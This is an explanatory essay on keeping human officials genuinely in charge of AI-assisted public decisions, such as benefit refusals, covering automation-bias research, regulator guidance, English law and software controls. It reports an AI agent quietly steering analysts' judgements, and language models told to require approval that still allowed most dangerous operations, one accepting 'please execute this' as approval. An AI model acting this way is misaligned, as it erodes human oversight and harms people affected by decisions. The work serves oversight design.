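Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the analysts had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. They remembered most of their choices correctly, so they had been paying attention.

Both options were defensible each time, so these results don't show that the analysts made mistakes. Someone without a strong view can sensibly accept a good argument. The trial was also small, and the cooperative wasn't real, so nobody stood to lose anything from bad advice. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. But an effect of 72 points is too large for these weaknesses to explain, and it concerns the kind of judgement an official is supposed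 to contribute.

### Why the two results differ

The admissions officers read the files themselves and saw a score beside each one. The analysts worked for about an hour with an agent that prepared the material, did the calculations and argued for a recommendation. The analysts' choices were also designed to be close, so a small influence could change them, whereas most university applicants were not near the admission cutoff.

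An investigator in the benefits office who sees 0.81 at the top of a file is more like the admissions officers. Suppose she instead asks an AI assistant to prepare the cook's file. If the assistant compares the employer's records with the cook's declaration month by month, it will find a gap of €1,600 because of the double wages in March, but it will find no gap if it compares both months together. An investigator who accepts the monthly comparison may well decide on a refusal without any recommendation from the software, and would honestly say the decision was hers.

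An office that bans recommendations but lets software choose the comparisons therefore keeps much of the software's influence. This evidence is new and comes from one small trial, while most earlier research is about scores and one-line recommendations.

### Following wrong advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job applicants with help from a simulated AI that in some rounds favoured candidates of a particular race. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates. With a biased AI, they favoured the group it recommended up to 90% of the time. Some followed it even when they thought its recommendations were poor.

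In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people online a prediction task and let them choose between an algorithm's recommendation and another person's. Some participants could then adjust the recommendation, and they intervened least when it was furthest from the truth. One likely reason is that cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too, and someone with no idea what the answer should be can't tell that a recommendation is far off.

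Officials did better in a well-known field study from Pennsylvania. In Allegheny County, child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a model shows them a risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault made the model display some scores incorrectly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

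The hotline workers probably resisted wrong scores because they had other evidence. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. In Sele and Chugunova's task, people had little to check the recommendation against. A recent trial at Georgia State University, where an algorithm flags students who may need help and advisers decide what to do, also supports this explanation. Schechtman and colleagues (2025), whose results Lee and colleagues summarise, estimate that advisers plausibly used information the algorithm lacked in about two-thirds of their interventions.

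Evidence is of little use to officials who don't have time to look at it or who expect trouble for disagreeing, as in Poland's employment offices. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that clerks changed the software's category for a jobseeker in fewer than one case in a hundred. It is hard to believe that software relying on a short questionnaire misplaced so few people, but the figure alone doesn't prove that clerks followed wrong advice, since a perfect system would need no changes. The figure also wouldn't include cases where a clerk got a different category by changing the answers.

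In Anthropic's trial, research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, and neither did distrust of AI, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes two older examples. When 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid, the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers with the aid. In another study, researchers gave estate agents and students manipulated asking prices for houses. The agents' valuations followed these prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted being influenced, but most of the agents said they had relied on the property and their own judgement. An office therefore can't find out how much its software influences officials just by asking them.

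### Rejecting right advice

People also ignore software that is better than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this tendency *Algorithm Aversion* in their paper of that name. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even though those forecasts were still better than the human ones.

Employers can also lose good staff when managers override a test's recommendations. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Managers who often hired against its recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner, which suggests that the managers were mostly overriding good advice.

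The most detailed evidence on who overrides well comes from bail decisions in the United States. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less to striking recent events.

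Rejecting right advice and catching wrong advice thus both depend partly on whether the official has relevant information that the software lacks. A vivid memory of a past error is a poor substitute for that information. Suppose a newspaper reports that the benefits office nearly refused the cook because of a payroll entry. For the next few months, investigators might dismiss every high score that involves irregular wages, including the ones that are right. They would be applying a new rule that nobody had adopted, while believing that they were exercising judgement.

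The harm from wrongly rejecting a machine's advice depends on the task. If an investigator wrongly rejects a recommendation to refuse payment, the office overpays someone and can try to recover the money. A child may be injured if a hotline worker wrongly rejects a warning about them.

### Following advice for some people and not others

Selective adherence is harder to notice because each decision can look reasonable alone. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a hypothetical decision about renewing teachers' contracts, with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants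 followed negative advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, and whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, and this time the researchers found no selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which they suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it, and the effect may fade as people forget the scandal. The civil servants also followed the algorithm no more than they followed the human expert, though it may still have influenced them.

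Two American studies found similar patterns in how people respond to risk scores for Black and white defendants. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen had 554 members of the public predict what defendants would do if released before trial. Showing them a risk score raised their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examines real judges in Kentucky, where a reform tied a recommended default to the score. Judges overrode the default with a harsher decision more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention.

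Discretion can also narrow a racial gap. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines the same Pennsylvania hotline that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. If the workers had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation would have been 20%, compared with 9% when they used their own judgement. The Kentucky judges and the hotline workers could both depart from a score, so that power alone doesn't determine whether the result is fairer. To find out, an office has to measure overrides in each direction, separately for each group.

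Opposite effects on different groups can also cancel out in an average. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a pretrial risk score in about half of roughly 1,900 cases. Overall, the score had little effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. It may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky, but the groups were small, so the evidence is only suggestive. In the larger admissions experiment, Lee and colleagues looked for effects within demographic groups and found none.

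### If the software is better than the official

The most serious objection to keeping officials in charge is that if the software is right more often than they are, overriding it will tend to do more harm than good. Claimants have some reason to share this concern, since a cook who is owed money cares more about getting it than about who decided.

In a yes-or-no decision, an official improves on the software only if more than half of their overrides are right. Suppose the software gets 900 out of 1,000 cases right, and an official overrides it in 60. If 40 of the overrides are right and 20 are wrong, the total rises to 920. If only 20 are right, it falls to 880. An official who is less accurate than the software overall can still help if they know which cases to leave alone.

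*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

That average combines two opposite results. The combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations, when the AI was better than people, but it did better than people alone, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were good at the task seem to have been better at judging when to trust the AI.

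Later evidence mostly supports the objection. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, then a leading AI model, scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the objection is now stronger wherever a public body uses a current system for a suitable task.

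In Anthropic's trial, the agent that changed so many minds also improved the analysts' work. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Only 11 people worked without the agent, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference this large probably isn't due to chance. The agent made the analysts more competent but less independent, and an office that measured only errors would have missed the loss of independence.

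Courts are an exception so far. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the Wisconsin trial to compare cash bail decisions made by the judge alone, by the judge with the risk score, and by the score alone. Seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made decisions less accurate.

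The objection is therefore right about some tasks. An official should probably leave the software's result alone when someone can check the answer, the software is clearly better at the task, and the official has no further information. Adding up declared income is an example. Many of the experiments behind the objection also use such tasks, because participants get only the information that the software was given.

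At the benefits office, by contrast, 84% of the refusals the software recommends are wrong, and the investigator can ask for payslips, which the model has never seen. She is therefore better than the software on the cases that reach her, so Vaccaro and colleagues' result would favour involving her. Angelova and colleagues' result suggests that she loses this advantage if she has no time to get the payslips, because her overrides are then little more than guesses.

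### What accuracy can't settle

An accuracy figure also depends on how much each kind of error counts. If the benefits office's software settled all 100,000 claims, it would wrongly refuse 4,200 and wrongly pay 1,200, so it would be right 94.6% of the time. Software that granted every claim would make only 2,000 mistakes and be right 98% of the time, so by this measure the office should stop checking claims. Most legislators would rightly object that some errors are worse than others, but the data cannot show how much worse missing an overpayment is than leaving a family without its rent.

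Even an accurate score can change how officials weigh risk. Green and Chen tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), with 2,140 members of the public acting as officials. Some decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. The risk score made participants' predictions more accurate. It also made participants in the pretrial group react more strongly to differences in risk, which increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. Participants in the loan group became more cautious, which reduced government aid by 8.3%.

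Nobody had told the participants in the loan experiment that caution mattered more than helping people repair their homes. But the score gave them a precise number for the risk of lending and none for how much the repairs would help. A benefits score has the same bias, because the investigator sees 0.81 for the risk that the cook's claim is wrong but no number for what happens to the cook if the housing support stops.

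Some overrides that look like mistakes are disagreements about values. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what happened after Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing people convicted of serious crimes. Higher scores led to longer sentences. But judges were lenient with young defendants, who often had high scores, and over time they used the scores less. The public-safety gains the designers expected didn't appear.

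If the only aim is to prevent crime, the judges made errors, since the score was right that young people reoffend more often. But many people think youth makes someone less to blame, and a judge who agrees has a reason to depart from an accurate score. A better prediction wouldn't resolve this, because the judge and the designers disagree about what a sentence is for.

Value choices shape a score before anyone sees it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that building AI decision systems means turning need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and risk into a probability, and that each translation involves a choice about what matters. These choices can also influence which options people come to see as realistic for themselves. Ji argues that debates about human oversight focus too much on whether the professional judges well, and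 too little on whether the person being judged can question the terms of the judgment.

A well-documented example of the first of those translations is software that American health systems used to offer extra care to patients with the greatest needs, examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The software scored patients by predicting what each would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, the software gave them lower scores than their illnesses warranted. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs well, so a doctor who checked its scores against actual costs would have found little wrong.

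Some decisions have no agreed target. A university admits a class with several aims in mind, and Lee and colleagues designed their experiment so that they didn't have to assume a correct answer for any applicant. The four choices in Anthropic's trial also had no agreed target. Whether a farming cooperative should care about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost depends on what its members want from their land, which can't be determined by testing the agent's accuracy.

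The cook's case also raises one of these questions. A better model might learn that double wages in March usually mean an employer's late entry, and stop flagging them. But suppose the cook really did earn €3,200 in March and nothing in February. Whether someone with that income should get housing support for February, for both months or for neither depends on how the law spreads income over time. The legislature has to settle that, and an investigator who disagrees with the software about it may be upholding the law over a rule that came from the training data.

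## Arranging human review so that the official decides

An investigator who thinks the software is wrong about the cook can act on that view only if her office has given her time, evidence and the power to change the result. Regulators in Britain and the EU have described these conditions in general terms, so each office has to work out the details.

### What the regulators ask for

Under the ICO's draft guidance, a person's involvement is meaningful enough to keep a decision from being solely automated if they:

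- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- can influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

An official has to review every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. The review must come before the office applies the decision to anyone, and the office should record what the reviewer did. Designing the software or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement in the decision. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

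The most practical advice comes from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, whose July 2025 guidance covers people, technology, process and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it calls for reviewers who look beyond the algorithm's inputs, screens that don't encourage automation bias, manageable workloads, and written policies backed by training and monitoring. The March 2025 consultation draft, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), lists questions for an office to ask itself, including whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm and whether they face negative consequences for disagreeing with it.

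Article 14 of the AI Act will apply to the high-risk systems in Annex III from December 2027. It requires suppliers to build these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Another article requires the public body to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Only the public body can make it safe for its staff to use the override that a supplier provides.

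### Judging the file before seeing the recommendation

People tend to rely too heavily on whatever they see first, which psychologists call *anchoring*. The Dutch Data Protection Authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor both suggest letting reviewers judge some cases before they see the AI's output.

Two experiments suggest that people defer less to an AI when they don't see its advice straight away. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to decide how to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make a decision before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than those who got the advice and an explanation straight away, but they liked the most effective designs least. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with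 an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer.

Judging first therefore makes reviewers more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. It suits the benefits office, where 84% of the recommended refusals are mistaken. It would be a worse choice for tasks that the software clearly does better than people, or for urgent ones, such as calls to a child-protection hotline.

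It also lets the office measure the software's influence directly. Suppose investigators provisionally grant 4,000 of the 5,000 flagged claims, then see the recommendations and change 1,000 of those grants to refusals. They now refuse 2,000 claims. At most 800 of those claims can be wrong, so at least 1,200 people lose money they are owed. Without the provisional outcomes, the office would see only that investigators overrode 60% of the recommendations, and might conclude that they were judging the claims independently.

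### What to put on the screen

Regulators give slightly different advice on showing scores. The EDPS wants systems to show confidence scores so that people can judge how reliable an output is. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that a number means little without context, and that a risk score shown in red can suggest fraud before anyone has established it.

The cook's 0.81 looks like an 81% chance that the claim is wrong, but only 16% of flagged claims are. If the office wants to show a number, "about one in six of the claims we flag turns out to be wrong" would mislead people less. Showing the specific discrepancy would be more useful, because an investigator can check it. She also needs the full wage records, not only the months the software compared. She must also be able to correct the data. The Dutch draft describes a manager who sees that a poor-performance alert concerns the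 wrong employee but has never learned how to change the system.

Explaining the software's recommendation can make a reviewer's decision better or worse. In an experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their choices became less accurate when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. Other research the EDPS cites found that simple explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and people had a reason to get it right. An office can't tell in advance whether an explanation will help, so it should test the explanation on past claims before adding it to live ones.

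Interface design can also make the work less dull. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses, which seems sensible. Others chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Investigators who did that would leave the hardest claims until last, so the office should assign claims rather than let investigators pick them.

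In a longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The researchers made six changes to the tutors' screens. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more stimulating, and the tutors valued being able to share cases with each other. But they still didn't know whether their corrections made any difference, and the researchers concluded that no interface could fix this. The lecturer had used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once. The study examined how the work felt, so it doesn't show whether the tutors caught more errors. Still, a benefits office could easily tell investigators which of their overrides had led to a change in the model.

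### Reasons, second reviewers and penalties

If an office asks for written reasons only when an investigator overrides the software, agreeing with it becomes quicker and can also become safer for the investigator. Polish job centres gave staff a handbook saying that the system recorded every change. The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites research in which an adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct the software's profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to "explain themselves".

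A better requirement would depend on the outcome. Every refusal or reduction would need written reasons, whether or not the software had recommended it, and a grant would need one line. The reasons should cite something the investigator found in the file herself, because people who have read a machine's argument tend to repeat it. At six minutes each, writing reasons for 1,000 refusals a year would take 100 hours.

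This rule pushes tired investigators towards granting claims, which is the safer error for a benefits office. A child-protection service would need the opposite rule, one that requires full reasons for closing a case.

**A second reviewer** can work in sequence, checking the first person's decision, or in parallel, judging the file without knowing what the first person thought. Parallel review better protects the second person's independence. But two 20-minute reviews take as much staff time as one 40-minute review, and may leave neither person enough time to get a payslip. One thorough review is therefore better for most claims, and the office can keep the second for the most serious cases. The Dutch draft also suggests pairing the person who decides with someone who understands the algorithm. In the benefits office, an analyst from the data unit could answer questions about the model, as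 long as the analyst had no say in the outcome.

Protecting reviewers from penalties matters at least as much as the design of the screen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says reviewers shouldn't be punished for mistakes, although the organisation should still check the quality of their work. In the benefits office, a perfect investigator would override most recommended refusals, so a manager who treated frequent overrides as a bad sign would discipline the best staff. The office could instead re-examine a sample of each investigator's grants and refusals.

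Protecting individuals won't help much if the office rewards the wrong results. According to the EDPS, many Robodebt staff processed debt notices without proper review, partly because managers had set targets for the number of notices. The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

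### How much a reviewer can check

At 40 minutes each, 5,000 flagged claims take about 3,300 hours a year, or two full-time officials. At five minutes each, they take about 420 hours, or a quarter of one official's time. The Dutch authority sets no minimum, because the right amount depends on the decision. For the benefits office, it might look like this:

| Time per claim | Officials needed | What the investigator can check | What she can't |
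|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.25 | Whether the flag is about the right person; whether the figures match the form; obvious slips, such as a misplaced comma | Why two figures differ; anything outside the file |
| 40 minutes | 2 | A year of wages against the declarations; earlier claims; the claimant's explanation and payslips, if they arrive promptly | Conflicting documents; an employer who doesn't reply |
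| 2 hours | 6 | The employer's account; disputed payslips; a difficult point of law | Faults that only show up across many claims |

With five minutes for the cook's claim, the investigator sees that the employer reported €3,200 for March and the cook declared €1,600. The software has read both figures correctly, so the refusal looks justified. With 40 minutes, she also notices that the employer reported no wages for February, so she asks for the payslips instead of approving a mistaken refusal.

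Reviews don't all have to take the same time. If the two officials cleared 3,000 claims by checking the records for 15 minutes each, they could spend nearly 80 minutes on each of the other 2,000. To make this safe, the office could let investigators grant a claim as soon as they were satisfied, but require them to hear from the claimant before refusing one.

An office that has only 420 hours for review would do better to examine the 625 or so highest-scoring claims properly and pay the rest. At least a quarter of those 625 should be wrong, judging by the model's results on the top 2,000, so the office could catch over 150 wrong claims. If it instead spent five minutes approving each of the 5,000 recommendations, it would wrongly refuse thousands of claims, and a court might well consider those refusals solely automated.

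With two officials, a review could go as follows:

1. The investigator opens the claim, the wage records and a note of the discrepancy, but not the score or the recommendation.
2. She asks the claimant about anything that doesn't fit, and the office keeps paying in the meantime.
3. She records a provisional outcome and the evidence for it.
4. She opens the recommendation, and notes whether it changes her mind and why.
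5. If she refuses or reduces the claim, she writes the reasons that the claimant will receive. The most serious cases then go to the legal officer.

### When supervision is enough

A person on the loop is enough supervision for actions that are low-stakes, easy to reverse and slow to take effect. Open Rights Group (2026), a British campaign group, sorts tasks in a similar way, by how much they vary and how badly an error could affect someone's rights. The tasks that worry it least are routine ones whose errors wouldn't interfere with human rights.

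The benefits office's software could, for example, send the letters that confirm its 95,000 unflagged claims, or about 380 each working day. A supervisor who read 20 a day would soon notice if every letter gave the wrong payment date, but would probably miss a single wrong one. That risk is acceptable for a letter, which the office can correct the next morning, but not for stopping a payment, because repaying the money later wouldn't undo an eviction.

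Human supervision might not have been enough to protect Uber's drivers. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company almost €825 million, partly for unlawful automated decisions (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). From 2018 to 2022, software had deactivated drivers' accounts with no human review (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Uber has appealed. A driver whose account closes can lose income the same day, so even an attentive supervisor might have stepped in too late.

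A common compromise is to have software decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person. This works only if the software can identify the doubtful cases, and the EDPS warns that systems often can't. The office can reduce the risk of missing them with fixed rules, such as sending a claim to an official whenever declared and recorded income conflict, regardless of the model's confidence score.

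A person in the loop isn't always the stronger safeguard, though. Faas and colleagues argue that someone who routinely approves every output provides no oversight. A supervisor who looks across thousands of claims may see that the model keeps flagging irregular wages, a pattern that an investigator with one file can't see. The benefits office therefore needs a supervisor on the loop as well as the investigators in it.

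### The duty to inquire in English law

The UK's safeguards for automated decisions don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved. A claimant could therefore have fewer specific rights when an official signs a refusal on a machine's advice than when the machine makes the refusal alone. An older rule of English public law may fill part of this gap.

The rule comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, a 1976 case about schools. A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools, which select their pupils, with comprehensives. It then had to choose pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The minister ordered the council to restore its predecessor's plan, which he could do only if the council was acting unreasonably.

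The minister lost. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister also hadn't found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

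In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues that this duty covers officials who rely on AI advice. When the advice materially influences a decision, a reasonable inquiry should examine whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How far the inquiry should go depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns councils in *AI in local decision making* that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they were.

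Lord Diplock's first question is just as useful for an investigator. She has to ask whether the cook is entitled to housing support. If she asks only whether the software's flag on the claim was reasonable, she can answer yes and still refuse someone who qualifies.

No investigator can evaluate a model in 40 minutes, so the office has to do it for her. It could give every investigator a page explaining what the model was built to predict, what data it was trained on, how often its flags are wrong, and which claimants it performs worst for. Without that page, the office would find it hard to show that it had asked these questions about the model.

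The duty is fairly weak, however. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court held that how much to inquire is mainly the public body's decision. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig, an administrative lawyer, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard can cope, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision. That is plausible, but the courts could reject the argument, and an office that had made modest checks would probably still win.

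Claimants may get more help from another case he discusses, *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information. The case concerned migrants whose visa applications and tax returns showed different earnings. The court held that the Home Office should have told them it suspected dishonesty and let them respond before refusing their applications. Likewise, an investigator who suspects the cook of hiding a month's wages should say so and let the cook respond before any refusal.

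### Do reviewers only take the blame?

Critics argue that human review mainly gives an organisation someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, US accident investigators found that she was too distracted to react in time, but also that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

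The charge is fair wherever reviewers have five minutes for each claim and a manager who dislikes overrides. But removing the reviewers wouldn't help claimants, who would get the same refusals and have nobody to ask about them. It makes more sense to match the blame to what each person controlled. The investigator is responsible for her reading of the evidence, her manager for the time she had, and the policy unit for the threshold at which claims are sent to her. The office should name these people in advance, because otherwise, when several people share responsibility, nobody may be held responsible.

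After a mistake, the office should first ask why its procedures let it through. To find out, it needs a record of how long the investigator had and what she could see. If she had the payslips in front of her and didn't read them, she is responsible for the mistake.

Investigators also need a way to avoid signing decisions they can't defend. The office could let them return a claim undecided if they haven't had time to settle it, and could keep paying the claimant meanwhile. If they returned 500 claims a year and each needed two hours, the manager could show the legislature that the office was about 1,000 hours short.

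## Enforcing the limits in software

An office can adopt written rules that investigators must judge a claim before they see the recommendation and that the evaluator must never stop a payment. People and programs can still break these rules, by mistake or under pressure, unless the case system makes that impossible.

### Why an instruction isn't enough

Many evaluators are now language models, and the easiest way to limit one is to write "only advise, never decide" in its instructions. But if the model also has a key to the payment system, it can still stop a payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent can technically do, the role its instructions give it, and the authority someone has granted it. Instructions may influence what a model does, but they don't enforce a limit by themselves.

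Instructing a model to require approval can be a weak safeguard. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested three language models from different families, all given the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, such as deleting a protected file. The models ruled on 150 proposed operations, five times each, and allowed 78% of the dangerous ones. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval and allowed every dangerous operation, while the other two sometimes required confirmation for harmless deletions. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49–71% of the time, even on settings meant to make answers repeatable.

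These were computer commands, not benefit claims, and a newer model or a better-worded instruction might produce much better results. But even a model that followed its instructions in 99.9% of cases would overstep in 100 of the office's 100,000 claims a year. A model without access to the payment system can't stop a payment, even if it badly misreads its instructions.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

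In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and user should have only the access the job requires. They also recommended starting from no access and adding permissions one by one. A forgotten rule then locks someone out, which people are more likely to notice than access granted by mistake.

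David Clark and David Wilson applied the accountants' separation of duties to software in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their model, people can change important records only through approved programs. The system lists who may run which program on which records, and whoever approves a program may not run it. In the benefits office, an investigator therefore uses a program to record a decision and can't type a new amount into the payments table. The engineer who wrote that program has no login for recording decisions.

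Software can also separate duties claim by claim, which helps a town with only four benefits staff. The same official can decide some claims and hear challenges to others, as long as the system blocks her from accessing challenges to her own decisions.

### The claim as a state machine

A *state machine* is a list of the states a case can be in and the permitted moves between them. The benefits office could use seven states: received, evaluated, awaiting decision, decided, notified, open to challenge, and executed.

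| Move | Who can trigger it | What the system demands |
|---|---|---|
| Received → evaluated | The evaluator | A key that can read this claim and add one evaluation to it |
| Evaluated → awaiting decision | Routing software, using the policy unit's threshold | A key that can put claims in queues and do nothing else |
| Awaiting decision → decided | A caseworker or investigator, plus the legal officer in the most serious cases | A personal login for each of them, and written reasons for any refusal or reduction |
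| Decided → notified | The letter service | A recorded decision with an official's name on it |
| Notified → open to challenge | The case system | Proof that the letter went out |
| Open to challenge → decided | An appeals officer | A personal login that doesn't appear earlier in the file |
| Open to challenge → executed | The payments unit | A single-use ticket for this decision, an expired time limit for challenges, and no challenge still open |

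The system rejects any move that isn't in the table, so a case can't go from evaluated to executed without an official. Grants need an extra move, straight from notified to executed, because nobody gains from delaying them. They also need a move back to an earlier state, for claimants who later challenge the amount. If the law lets the office automate some grants, a separate program can hold a key that only lets it record full grants.

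The payments unit's ticket is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a *capability*, an unforgeable proof that its holder may do something. It has to name the claim, the outcome and the exact amount. Jing describes two failures that led to this requirement. One version of the system checked only the description of an approved action, so an attacker could get approval, swap the file and run something else. Another blocked only 78% of attempts to reuse an old approval, until each approval was limited to a single use. In the benefits office, an approved reduction of €50 shouldn't also authorise one of €500, or a second one next month.

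The same system can enforce the order of a review by keeping the recommendation locked until the investigator saves a provisional outcome, but it can't make her read the payslips before she does so.

### When nobody acts

Every waiting state needs a time limit, and someone has to program what happens when it expires. If the software then treated the recommendation as approved, and investigators fell 20 claims a week behind, around 1,000 people a year would lose their claims without anyone looking at them. If those claims resembled the rest, some 840 of these people would have claimed correctly. Letting a claimant's silence trigger the decision is no better, since Robodebt and MiDAS both imposed debts on people who had not answered their questions.

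When the deadline passes without a decision, the system can alert a manager, pass the claim to another investigator, or start provisional payments under a rule that officials have set. None of these steps settles the claim. Some permit laws treat an authority's silence as approval, but legislatures chose that rule, and it favours the applicant. Programmers should not copy it to make refusals automatic.

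*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a system for cases such as appeals against health insurers' refusals. Its human review is a state machine with nine states, in which "timed out" is separate from "approved" and any unlisted move between states produces an error. But the software chooses how much review a case gets, and two of its four levels let the result take effect without a person. In one of 11 test cases, it upheld an insurer's refusal at a level where people check only a tenth of the results. A benefits office should design its state machine so that no result can take effect without a person.

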